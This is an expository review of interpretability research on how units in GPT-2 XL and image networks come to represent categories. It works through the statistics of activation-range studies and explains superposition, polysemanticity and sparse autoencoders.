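Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) propose in *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* that a target unit combines the clipped subsets into a category that differs from those of its precursors. For example, they label the category of unit 121 in the second layer "unverified assertions". One of its precursors responds to legal vocabulary in general, including "patent", "lawsuit" and "plaintiff", but the target shares only tokens such as "accusations", "allegations" and "charges" with it. The tokens "claim" and "allegedly" come from both this precursor and two others, labelled "document elements" and "linguistic elements", as the co-activation effect predicts.

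The labels depend on interpretation. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, sorted the tokens into clusters, and the authors say that these clusters are not intrinsic to the network. In another of their examples, a unit labelled "cultural & social contexts" takes "Argentine" and "Juan" from one precursor, "transfer" and "stint" from another, and "goalkeeper" and "relegation" from a third. The authors present these as three distinct subcategories, but all six words would fit in a report about a footballer's career.

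The study gives three measurements in support of restructuring:

- **Convergence.** Subsets that one target took from different precursors had an average similarity of 0.453. The authors conclude that the subsets partly converge, because co-activation makes them alike while the weight effect keeps them different. This explanation would fit almost any value between unrelated and identical.
- **Dispersion.** The shared tokens did not form a tight group in the precursor's range of activations. In 88 per cent of cases, the average difference between their activations was larger than the lower quartile of the differences among all 100 core tokens. The authors infer that priming alone does not decide which tokens the target takes. But a random selection would usually pass this test too. For activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average difference between two tokens is 0.33, and the lower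 quartile is only 0.13.
- **Distance.** Tokens in a precursor's cluster were less similar to tokens in the target's clusters than to one another, by 0.142 on average. The difference had this sign in more than 99 per cent of cases. However, GPT-4o had grouped the tokens by meaning, so a cluster should be more similar to itself than to most other clusters, including those of the same unit. The same measurement between clusters of a single precursor would show how much of the difference comes from the change of layer.

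### What follows from the arithmetic

Much of the proposal is true of any weighted sum. If the weight W is positive, raising a precursor's activation by 1 raises the sum s by W. If the activation is positive, raising W by 1 raises s by that activation. Both statements hold for trained and untrained networks, provided everything else stays the same.

The size of the effects is still an open question. The ten strongest precursors might determine most of the target's ranking, or the other inputs might outweigh them. This means a correlation near zero was possible, so a positive one provides some information. Pichat and colleagues generally describe their results as "compatible" with the hypotheses and their work as exploratory.

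The co-activation effect needs a more careful definition, because several active precursors can produce the same weighted sum as one. Suppose three precursors each have a weight of 1. If the token "alleged" activates all three at 1, and "lawsuit" activates one at 3 and the others at 0, both tokens produce a sum of 3. The number of active precursors predicts a higher activation only if it also increases the sum. To test for a separate effect, researchers would have to compare tokens with the same weighted sum but different numbers of active precursors. If the sum included every input, the number of active precursors should make no difference.

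The later papers give co-activation a special role. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), by the same group, states that priming and weights cannot clip a subset without co-activation. But a strong enough input from one precursor can have the same effect as weaker inputs from several.

Because the study uses average activations, it can also count a token as a case of co-activation when the two units are never active together. For example, one precursor might respond to "charge" in sentences about crime and another might respond to it in sentences about batteries, but the token could still be a core token of both.

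### Averages over thousands of units

Correlations between averages can be much higher than correlations between individual measurements. The single-unit plots in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* suggest this, since the paper describes their upward trends for priming and weight as less pronounced than those in the combined data.

Suppose the linear correlation between a token's rank and its activation in the precursors is r within each unit, and that the scatter around the trend is independent from one unit to the next. If researchers average the precursor activations at each rank over N units before calculating the correlation, they get

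R = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/N)

With N = 6,400, R is about 0.99 when r = 0.1 and about 0.97 when r = 0.05. Averaging leaves the trend the same size but removes most of the scatter. Rank correlations behave similarly, so a value of 0.94 or 0.99 for the combined data is compatible with a very weak relationship inside each unit.

The comparisons between precursors may involve only ten averages, one for each rank of connection weight. Ten values in perfect order except for one swapped pair of neighbours have a rank correlation of 0.988, the same as the reported figure for the range of activations.

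The average of 0.976 for co-activation looks stronger because it comes from separate calculations for each unit, but it may also have been calculated from averages, this time over tokens with the same number of precursors. Such a high value would be hard to reach with individual tokens, because many share the same number of precursors and these ties limit the correlation. For example, if 60 tokens appear in no precursor's list, 30 in one and 10 in two, the highest possible rank correlation is about 0.87. The correlation across individual tokens in each unit, with its spread over the 6,400 units, would be more informative.

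### Inputs that the test leaves out

The units of the second MLP layer do not directly take the first layer's activations as inputs. They take the 1,600 numbers of the residual stream, to which the first layer has added its output. Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, a copy of the documentation for OpenAI's data, shows how the connection weight accounts for this. The calculation takes the vector that a precursor adds to the stream for each unit of activation, rescales its entries, multiplies them by the target's input weights and adds up the products. Leaving out a few constants, the target's weighted sum is

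s = (P + E + H) / r + b

where P is the contribution of all 6,400 first-layer units, E is the contribution of the embedding, H is the contribution of the attention heads, and r is the factor by which the model rescales the stream. The correlations use ten of the 6,400 terms in P.

Those ten have the largest positive weights, but the others may matter more in total. Suppose all the units have an activation of 1, the ten strongest weights are each 0.5, and the other 6,390 vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ten add 5 to the sum, and the rest typically add or subtract up to about 4. The selection also leaves out every precursor with a negative weight, so it cannot show which tokens the first layer keeps out of the target's category.

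The embedding, E, is a more serious problem because both layers receive it through the residual stream. Two units can therefore respond to the same tokens without any connection between them. If a first-layer unit and a second-layer unit both have input weights that favour legal vocabulary, their core tokens will overlap even if W is zero.

This could also explain why strongly connected units share more tokens. If first-layer units tend to add vectors to the stream that resemble the patterns they respond to, their connection weights would be largest for targets that respond to the same patterns in the embedding. The precursor would then reinforce a category that the target could form without it. OpenAI's data could be used to check this, because they include weights between tokens and units, calculated from the embeddings alone. If these weights predict most of a target's core tokens, the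 precursors may contribute little.

The second block's attention heads (H) also come between the two MLP layers. *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), an earlier paper on the same model, reports 25 heads in each block. The heads add context to the stream, such as whether "charge" follows "criminal" or "battery". They can also pass on a precursor's output by an indirect route, which the connection weight does not measure.

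### A shuffled control and an intervention

A shuffled-weights control would show how much the correlations depend on the actual connections. Researchers would keep the recorded activations but replace each target's real precursors with ten random first-layer units. They would randomly assign the original ten weights to these units, then repeat the analysis, including the averaging. Doing this 1,000 times would show the range of correlations that arises without the real connections. If that range included values around 0.94 or 0.99, the published figures would provide little evidence about how precursors shape a category.

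To control for the shared embedding, the replacements could be units whose input weights are similar to those of the real precursors but whose connections to the target are weak. They would respond to much the same tokens but contribute little to the target's activation. If they produced equally high correlations, the embedding would be the likelier explanation. If the real precursors produced clearly higher correlations, the connections would also matter to some extent.

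Researchers could test this directly by intervening on the legal precursor of unit 121. They would run the model on many sentences that contain "accusations", "claim" and other tokens that the two units share. At those tokens, they would replace the precursor's activation with its average over ordinary text and record the change in unit 121. If they held the attention heads' outputs and the rescaling factor r fixed, they could calculate the result in advance, because unit 121's weighted sum would fall by W/r times the fall in the precursor's activation.

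It is unknown whether this fall would be large enough to change the category. Researchers could recalculate the target's average activations and count how many of the shared tokens dropped out of its top 100. They could then replace the activations of all ten precursors at once and compare the result with that of doing the same to ten random units with equally large outputs. If most of the shared tokens remained in the top 100, other inputs would be enough to keep them there. Repeating the test while letting the attention heads respond would include effects through the indirect routes.

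Interventions have cast doubt on descriptions of this model's units. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for Bills and colleagues. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". A label such as "legal concepts" may therefore fit a unit's core tokens without correctly describing the unit's effect on the rest of the network.

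The same method could make the co-activation effect testable. With the heads and the rescaling factor fixed, the reductions in s from removing two precursors add up, but the effects on category membership may not. Suppose a token's weighted sum is 3 above the level needed for the top 100, and each of two precursors contributes 2. Removing either one leaves the token in the category, but removing both takes it out. If many tokens behaved this way, membership would depend on the precursors jointly, even though the sum has no separate term for co-activation.

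## Whether activation strength separates subcategories within a unit

If a target unit takes "accusations" and "charges" from a legal precursor but not "patent", something must distinguish these tokens. The precursor passes on only one number for each token, its activation. In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the size of that number is enough to separate them. They hypothesized that distinct ranges of a unit's activation correspond to distinct subcategories, and called this intra-neuronal attention. Despite the name, it does not involve attention heads.

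### Bands and thresholds

In the purest form of the hypothesis that activation strength separates subcategories, each subcategory has its own range of activations within a unit. For example, a legal unit's activation might be between 1 and 2 for words about patents, between 2 and 3 for words about courts, and between 3 and 4 for words about accusations. If the hypothesis is right, each range should contain few tokens from other subcategories, and tokens with similar activations should be similar in meaning, in the middle of the scale as well as at the top.

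We have no reason to expect a plain weighted-sum unit to sort subcategories into separate bands of activation strength, because very different inputs can produce the same weighted sum. For example, words about patents and words about accusations can be mixed together across the unit's whole activation range.

Activation and meaning would still be related in such a unit. Two groups of inputs with different centres usually have different average sums, so we would expect their mean activations to differ with or without bands.

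Inputs should also become more similar to each other as activation rises. Suppose the weight vector w and all the inputs have length 1, and each input in a group has a component c along w. If the remaining parts of the inputs are unrelated to each other, the average cosine similarity within the group is c², so raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the similarity from 0.25 to 0.36. The overlap between ranges is therefore a better test of the hypothesis than average activation or a gentle rise in similarity.

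Later layers would also need a way to use the bands. An MLP unit adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation a, to the residual stream. Activations of 1.5 and 3.5 produce vectors of different lengths that point the same way. A later unit can select the top band by having a suitable bias. But it cannot select the middle band from this input alone, because its weighted sum either rises or falls steadily with a. For that, the network needs several units and a further layer to combine them, for example as

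ReLU(a − 2) − 2 ReLU(a − 2.5) + ReLU(a − 3)

This combination is zero up to a = 2, rises to 0.5 at a = 2.5 and returns to zero at a = 3. A network could learn it, but the top band is much easier to use.

### Five clusters of tokens

Pichat and colleagues reused the data from their earlier work, the 100 core tokens of each unit in the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. They divided each unit's core tokens into five clusters by meaning, once with an algorithm that grouped the tokens' embeddings and once with GPT-4. They then compared the clusters' activations. The analysis included only units with at least six tokens in every cluster, roughly a third of each layer.

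For each unit, the researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks across several groups, to check whether activations differed between the five clusters. They also ordered the clusters by mean activation and measured the gap between the lowest and highest means in standard deviations.

| Source of clusters | Layer | Units tested | Units with a significant difference | Average gap, lowest to highest |
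|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | First | 2,194 | 21% | 0.82 |
| Embeddings | Second | 2,192 | 31% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | First | 2,316 | 18% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | Second | 1,942 | 30% | 1.09 |

Most units showed no significant difference, but more did than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance, so some of the differences are probably real. If the test's assumptions hold, the results for the embedding clusters imply a real difference in at least 17 per cent of the tested units in the first layer and 28 per cent in the second. But a weighted sum would produce such differences anyway, because clusters of similar embeddings have different centres.

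The clusters' activation ranges overlapped heavily. For each GPT-4 cluster, Pichat and colleagues counted all the core tokens whose activations lay between the cluster's lowest and highest values, then divided by the number of tokens in the cluster. The ratio would be 1 if a cluster's range contained only its own tokens. The averages were between 4.9 and 5.1 in the first layer and between 4.5 and 4.7 in the second.

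The researchers then worked in the opposite direction. They divided the core tokens into four equal groups by activation and measured how similar the embeddings were within each group.

| Layer | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.364 | 0.393 |
| Second | 0.375 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.426 |

Similarity rises steadily, but only by about 0.05 in total. When an algorithm placed the boundaries at natural breaks in the activations instead, similarity rose from 0.389 to 0.467 in the first layer and from 0.444 to 0.501 in the second.

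Pichat and colleagues also report that nearly all the equal groups were less similar than the top quarter of token pairs for the same unit. That standard is very demanding, and a random group would usually fail it too.

They describe the relationship between activation and meaning as "tenuous" and limited to the most strongly activating tokens. They suggest that a unit singles out one subcategory at its highest activations instead of dividing its whole activation range into bands. This is a weaker claim, and later layers could use such a unit more easily, but a plain weighted sum would also produce the gentle rise in similarity.

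The similarity measure may miss some structure because the researchers based it on the model's input embeddings. They note that the vectors each layer receives might show a closer relationship.

### The gap that ranking creates

Ordering the clusters by their means guarantees a gap even if the clusters are random, and the size of that gap can be calculated. The gaps of 0.82 to 1.09 standard deviations may therefore be less substantial than they look.

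1. Suppose 100 tokens fall at random into five clusters of 20, and their activations have a standard deviation of σ.
2. The mean of 20 random activations has a standard deviation of σ/√20, or about 0.224σ.
3. The highest and lowest of five independent values from a normal distribution are, on average, 2.326 standard deviations apart.
4. The expected gap between the lowest and highest cluster means is therefore 2.326 × 0.224σ, or about 0.52σ.

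Chance alone could account for roughly half to two thirds of the reported gaps. Unequal cluster sizes increase the gap expected by chance, because the means of small clusters vary more. With clusters of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens, the expected gap is about 0.56σ.

Ranking can also explain most of the pattern in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. Pichat and colleagues emphasise that the top two clusters are further apart than the others. For the embedding clusters in the first layer, the four gaps from bottom to top are 0.24, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.28. Five random means sorted by size also have wider gaps at both ends than in the middle, in the ratio 0.67 to 0.50. The top gap could be slightly larger than the bottom one because activations become rarer towards the maximum, so a few very high values can raise one cluster's mean.

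The overlap ratios are also close to chance. If 20 of 100 tokens are picked at random, their range contains about 92 of the 100 on average, a ratio of 4.6. Random clusters of 10 to 30 tokens, as above, give an average ratio of 5.2. The reported ratios of 4.5 to 5.1 therefore rule out clean bands and provide little sign of partial ones. But the ratio could miss partial bands, because one unusual token can stretch a cluster's range across most of the scale.

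Researchers could estimate the chance values by keeping each unit's clusters fixed, shuffling the activations among its tokens and repeating the analysis many times. The observed separation would probably still exceed chance. But two bell curves with means 0.82 standard deviations apart share about 68 per cent of their area, so a token's activation would be a poor guide to its cluster.

### Bell curves in hidden states

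A second line of research reaches a much more favourable conclusion. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that different concepts occupy different activation ranges of the same "neuron", with limited overlap. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the hidden state, which is the residual stream vector after a given layer. Their main experiments used the next-to-last layer.

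The researchers studied the language models BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B using five labelled data sets: film reviews from IMDB and SST2, short messages labelled by emotion, news stories from AG-News, and encyclopedia entries from DBPedia-14. The "concepts" were the labels, such as sport or business. For GPT-2 and Llama, the researchers recorded the hidden state when the model was about to produce the label.

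For each label, the values of a coordinate formed a roughly normal distribution. In Llama, between 91 and 100 per cent of coordinates, depending on the data set, stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal curve throughout the cumulative distribution. Haider and colleagues then gave each concept c a range on coordinate j of layer l:

AR(l, j, c) = [μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate for texts with label c. The number τ sets the width. They chose τ = 2.5, which covers about 99 per cent of a normal distribution. They call the whole method NeuronLens.

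Two concepts can both have perfect bell curves over the same range of activation, so the bell shape does not itself show that their ranges are separate. In GPT-2, the curves for all four types of news story overlapped in this way on one coordinate, while another coordinate partly separated them.

The paper's measurements show "limited overlap" for some models and data sets but not for others. In BERT, 86 per cent of the comparisons between pairs of DBPedia labels had an overlap below 25 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in GPT-2 and 27 per cent in Llama. For emotions in Llama, only 4 per cent of comparisons had an overlap below 25 per cent, while 42 per cent had an overlap above 75 per cent.

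Haider and colleagues also compared texts from different parts of a range. On one Llama coordinate, stories near the mean for science and technology were about microprocessors, and those near the upper end were about the business of technology, such as subscription plans. This suggests that the subject changes gradually along the range. However, the language model that identified the themes was given the end each text came from, so the comparison was not blind.

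### Erasing one concept

Haider and colleagues tested the ranges by trying to make a model fail on one label without harming its performance on the others. They selected the coordinates with the largest average absolute values for that label, taking the top 30 per cent in Llama and the top 50 per cent in GPT-2 and BERT. They then set these coordinates to zero, either for every text (full masking) or only when a coordinate's value fell inside the label's range (range masking).

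The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the labels in each data set.

| Model and data set | Target label, full masking | Target label, range masking | Other labels, full masking | Other labels, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
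| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking was almost as effective on the target and lowered accuracy less on the other labels. This advantage was largest for Llama on DBPedia, at about 25 percentage points, but Llama still lost 66 points on the other labels. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other labels.

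The side effects can remain large because the range for one label can also contain many of another label's values. Suppose a coordinate has the same standard deviation for two labels, with means two standard deviations apart. The range for the first label then contains 99 per cent of its own values and 69 per cent of the other label's values. With means three standard deviations apart, it still contains 31 per cent of the other label's values.

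The improvement is still evidence that the distributions differ. If they were the same, both methods would change nearly the same values and do nearly the same damage. But any shift in the mean will leave some of the other labels' values unchanged, so the experiment does not show that later layers treat each range as a separate signal.

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They mainly tested sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations, but they also measured the original coordinates of the model Gemma-2-2B. They scored each coordinate from 0, if its distributions were identical for all labels, to 1, if they were completely separate. The averages on five data sets were between 0.31 and 0.41. The square of a coordinate's score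 is the share it provides of the information needed to identify the label, so a coordinate that scores 0.34 provides only about 12 per cent.

On these original coordinates, range masking was about as selective as full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues measured selectivity as the target label's loss of accuracy minus the average loss for the other labels. On DBPedia, selectivity was 16.8 points for range masking and 16.9 for full masking. Range masking had a clear advantage in preserving general language ability. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 0.7 to 2.3, while full masking raised it by 11 to 24.

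### Why the two studies disagree

Pichat and colleagues studied single MLP units, whereas a hidden-state coordinate combines contributions from the embedding and every layer up to that point. Separate bell curves in a hidden-state coordinate therefore show that the network as a whole has begun to sort its inputs, not that a single unit does so.

Haider and colleagues recorded activations just before the model named a label. Separation is more likely there, because the hidden state must differ between labels for the model to answer correctly. They had also fine-tuned GPT-2 to name these labels, and for Llama they kept only texts that it labelled correctly.

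The labels in their main experiments describe whole documents, whereas Pichat and colleagues grouped single tokens by meaning. Pichat and colleagues also used each token's average activation, and averaging can hide differences between the senses of a word.

But the type of label cannot be the whole explanation. Haider and colleagues repeated the erasure test in Llama with pronouns, punctuation marks and verb forms, and range masking again did less harm to the alternatives. For "they", range masking reduced accuracy by 61 points on the target and 9 on the other pronouns, while full masking reduced it by 50 and 40. Fereidouni and colleagues' labels for parts of speech and names had separation scores of 0.34 and 0.31, near the bottom of their results but not far from the scores for documents.

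The restriction to core tokens may matter more. The top 100 tokens make up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, and a clear difference between two categories can shrink when only the highest activations are compared. Suppose that activations in two categories are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2. Above a threshold of 3, the averages are 3.28 and 3.53. The gap has fallen from 2 to 0.24, which is about two thirds of the standard deviation that remains within each group. The core tokens would also include very few members of the first category, even though the unit may separate the two categories well at ordinary activations.

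Differences in layer depth explain much of the apparent conflict. Pichat and colleagues looked at the first two of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Haider and colleagues examined all 12 layers of the smaller GPT-2 and found heavy overlap between concepts in the early layers. Distinct curves appeared around layers 5 and 6 and became easier to separate later. The two studies therefore agree on the early layers, where they are most comparable. Neither tests MLP units in late layers over their full range of activations.

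### The full range in image units

La Rosa and colleagues split the full activation range of each unit in image networks into five parts and often found what they call progressive specialisation. In networks with ReLU, low activations matched general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones matched more specific objects. One unit responded to streets throughout its range, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. This pattern is closer to nested categories than to separate bands, and raising a threshold along a single scale can produce it.

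Another unit fits the hypothesis better. Its labels included "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different activation ranges. But an image unit has a separate activation at each position in the picture, and La Rosa and colleagues found that low activations often surround the object that produces the high ones. A low range can therefore mark an object's edge or background instead of a second category.

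In a network without ReLU, the middle range, which contained the activations near zero, was the least informative. In that range, 95 per cent of labels resembled those from untrained networks, compared with 5 per cent at each end. Strongly negative activations can thus have their own meaning, which a list of the inputs that activate a unit most would not show.

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), masking these ranges one at a time suggested that the network uses activations of every size, not just the highest. This supports studying the whole scale, but it does not show that each range has its own meaning, because any non-zero activation contributes to the sums in the next layer.

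Activation strength may also fail to separate categories among a unit's strongest activations. *DUNE* (2026), a method for analysing image units that respond to several concepts, relies on those concepts appearing together in this top range. Mu and Andreas's results support this assumption for some units, because the unrelated concepts they found were all among the highest activations.

Activation patching could test for bands directly. Researchers could take a sentence about patents that activates the imaginary legal unit at 1.5 and raise the activation to 2.5 and then 3.5, keeping the unit's inputs and the rest of its layer fixed. If later layers respond to each band differently, words about courts should become more likely at 2.5 and less likely again at 3.5. If the activation only measures strength, raising it should keep shifting the same predictions in the same direction.

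## Units that answer to several unrelated categories

A unit outputs a single number, so if it responds equally strongly to two unrelated things, that number does not indicate which is present. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic units from multifaceted ones, which also respond to many types of input, though those inputs may be related. Chris Olah and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2017 with a unit in an image model that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

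### Lipstick and wild boar

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked at the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the next-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. The images for unit 1929 included lipsticks and wild boars.

The unit might respond to one broad category that people fail to recognise, such as tapering shapes. Whether a unit appears to respond to one category or several depends largely on how its images are described. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, list unit 1506 of the same layer as polysemantic because it responds to clock faces, tall birds and combination locks. Dreyer and colleagues describe its images as white spots on dark round objects or on wings, which sounds more like a single texture.

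A unit with an "either" rule responds to any of several inputs, whether or not they belong together. With a low threshold, the knife unit responded to guns and spatulas, and a later layer could use the fact that both are hand-held tools. A unit for lipsticks or boars uses the same arithmetic. It is polysemantic if later layers never use the combination and need other units to tell lipsticks from boars. The clearest cases, according to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), are units that combine statistically independent input features.

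To separate the two meanings, Dreyer and colleagues calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to unit 1929 for each image. (For a plain weighted sum, these contributions are the terms wᵢxᵢ.) They then used the contributions to sort the images into two groups, which separated the lipsticks from the boars. The split alone is weak evidence of two meanings, because the algorithm always returns two groups when set to find two. But if unit 1929 were responding to a tapering shape shared by lipsticks and boars, that shape would probably have reached it through the same lower units in both cases.

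Automatic measures can exaggerate polysemanticity. Haider and colleagues count a coordinate of the hidden state as polysemantic if it is among the top 30 per cent for more than one label. In GPT-2, the two labels for IMDB film reviews shared over 60 per cent of these coordinates, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance. But much of the overlap could reflect what the reviews have in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another confound in language models, where a unit may seem to respond to several concepts because one word has several senses.

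### A category that no unit carries

If units share categories, a later layer can still separate them by combining activations. Suppose two units respond to three things as follows.

| Input | First unit, a₁ | Second unit, a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 |
| Wild boar | 1 | 1 |

Neither unit responds only to boars, but the direction (1, 1), which combines both units equally, represents them. A later unit can compute

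boar = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

This gives 1 for the boar and 0 for the others. Similarly, ReLU(a₁ − a₂) picks out the lipstick. The code fails when a picture contains both a lipstick and a clock, because their activations add up to (1, 1) and the later unit responds as it would to a boar. If such pictures are rare, the mistake has little effect on overall accuracy.

### Mixing by rotation

A coordinate can respond to several categories even when there are enough coordinates for each category to have its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which two categories start on separate axes and a 45-degree rotation makes each coordinate respond to both. The two categories' directions are still at right angles, and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation without losing information.

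This explanation predicts that some rotation will give every category its own coordinate. It suits the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in the calculations, but not MLP units or unit 1929. Their activation functions operate on each weighted sum separately, so rotating the activations would generally change what the network computes.

### Five categories in two dimensions

Superposition is the storing of more categories than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it with small networks that had to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrow layer and recover it. In their simplest example, five inputs stand for five categories of unequal importance, and the narrow layer has two dimensions:

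h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here x is the list of inputs, x′ is the reconstruction, and Iᵢ is the importance of category i. Each column of W is a category's direction in the narrow layer. Each input is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

When all the inputs were usually present, the network gave the two most important categories a dimension each and dropped the others. With S at 80 per cent, it kept four categories as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

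The pentagon works because the readout can filter out most of the interference. Suppose the directions have length 1 and only the first category is present, at full strength. Reading along the five directions gives

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 removes the two smaller positive ones, but it also lowers the correct value to 0.69. Longer directions can restore that value to 1, but an input of 0.5 then gives an output of about 0.28.

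Shi and colleagues use a smaller case to show why rarity matters. Two on/off categories share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. Each is present independently with probability p. The readout fails only when both are present, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². Storing one category and always reporting the other as absent gives an expected squared error of p. If p is 0.1, sharing the dimension reduces the expected error from 0.1 to 0.02.

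In the same case, the best linear probe explains only half of each category's variation, however rare the categories are, while the ReLU readout explains 89 per cent when p is 0.1. Superposition is therefore one reason a linear probe can miss a category.

Networks can still drop categories that are rare compared with the others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that toy networks represented more frequent categories better, and that most directions were close to either full length or zero length. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial stage in which some categories already overlap while the network drops others.

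### From shared dimensions to shared units

The pentagon does not show which units share categories, because the narrow layer has no activation function and its axes can rotate freely. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to that layer and trained networks with ten categories and five units.

When each category was present at least half the time, every unit represented a single category. At rates between about 20 and 50 per cent, the three most important categories kept their own units, and the next three shared two units in a binary code like the one for lipstick, clock and boar. Between 5 and 8 per cent, all five units were polysemantic and together represented eight categories. At 4 per cent or less, each category corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of units.

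These are the best results of 1,000 training runs at each setting, and the task was artificial. The network only had to copy its input, so the ReLU in the middle made the task harder, which Elhage and colleagues consider a significant weakness of the model. The experiment shows that sharing units can lower the loss, so superposition is a plausible cause of polysemantic units in larger networks.

If superposition is the main reason units respond to several unrelated categories, categories that share a unit should rarely occur together, the directions that represent them should overlap, and sharing should decline as layers get wider.

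### Collisions at the start of training

Lecomte and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that units can become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough units for every category. Random starting weights make some unit slightly better than the rest at responding to a given category, and training strengthens that advantage. If the same unit starts out best for two categories, it may end up responding to both.

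With n categories and m units, any two categories have a 1 in m chance of starting with the same best unit. There are about n²/2 pairs of categories, so about n²/(2m) pairs start with the same best unit. In the simplest model, roughly half of these pairs keep sharing a unit, which leaves about n²/(4m) shared units. For 256 categories and 1,024 units, the formula gives 16. Simulations with 256 to 4,096 units roughly matched this formula.

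The collisions persist in this model because the shared unit's activation is positive for one category and negative for the other, so the readout can separate them. A ReLU unit would output zero for the second category. The training inputs also contained only one category at a time, so sharing never caused a mistake. The mechanism might be weaker in networks whose inputs contain many categories at once.

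Widening the network could help distinguish the two explanations. Doubling the units should halve the number of shared ones under the collision account, whereas under superposition sharing should largely stop once the network has room for every useful category. But nobody knows how many categories a real network would use. Shi and colleagues add that lists of what each unit responds to cannot identify the cause, because they do not show whether the directions overlap.

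### Categories inherited from precursors

*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* looks to the previous layer for the source of a unit's several meanings. Pichat and colleagues treat each group of tokens that a unit shares with one of its precursors as a separate category dimension. A token's coordinate on that dimension is its average similarity to the tokens in the group. They propose that tokens that activate the unit moderately each belong to one dimension, which makes the unit look polysemantic, and that the tokens that activate it most lie where several dimensions intersect.

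The test covered 614 units in the second MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and compared each unit's ten most activating core tokens with its ten least activating ones. The top tokens had higher average coordinates in 78 per cent of units, but by only 0.027 on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 23 per cent of units. Rank correlations were much higher, from 0.78 to 0.85, for an "average neuron" that combined 612 units, so averaging had removed most of the scatter.

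Part of the small difference may come from the measure, which apparently compares a token that belongs to a group with itself, giving a similarity of 1. Suppose the token's similarity to all other tokens is 0.45 and a unit's groups contain 40 tokens in total, the minimum number of different tokens in this test. If the groups are equal in size, belonging to one of them raises the token's average coordinate by 0.55/40, or about 0.014, which is half the reported difference. The co-activation effect would tend to give the top tokens this increase more often.

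The account also predicts that the inputs that activate a unit most strongly will be the most alike. Unit 1929 is a counterexample, at least in a late layer of an image network, because its top 100 images include both lipsticks and boars, which are unrelated. But the separate lower-layer contributions that Dreyer and colleagues found fit the idea that each meaning has its own precursors.

Pichat and colleagues say their view is "not opposed" to superposition. Both accounts can be true, because a unit may inherit its categories from different precursors while the network benefits from storing them together.

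### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

To find categories that no single unit represents, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions. They usually call these directions features and the whole set a dictionary.

1. Run the original model on a large amount of text and save the activation vector h for each token.
2. Convert h into a much longer vector, z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ). Solinsky and Pakhomov made theirs 32 times as long.
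3. Reconstruct the original vector as ĥ = W_d z + b_d.
4. Adjust the weights and biases by gradient descent to lower the loss, L = |h − ĥ|² + λΣzᵢ.

The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity in z, scaled by λ. Another version, TopK, replaces this penalty by keeping only the k largest entries of z. In both versions, each entry of z is the activation of a weighted-sum unit, so a feature has an extension like any other unit. The matching column of W_d is the feature's direction.

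The penalty can help the autoencoder find the boar direction in the earlier example. If the autoencoder reconstructs (1, 1) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has an activation of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of only 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. This assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making directions longer and activations smaller.

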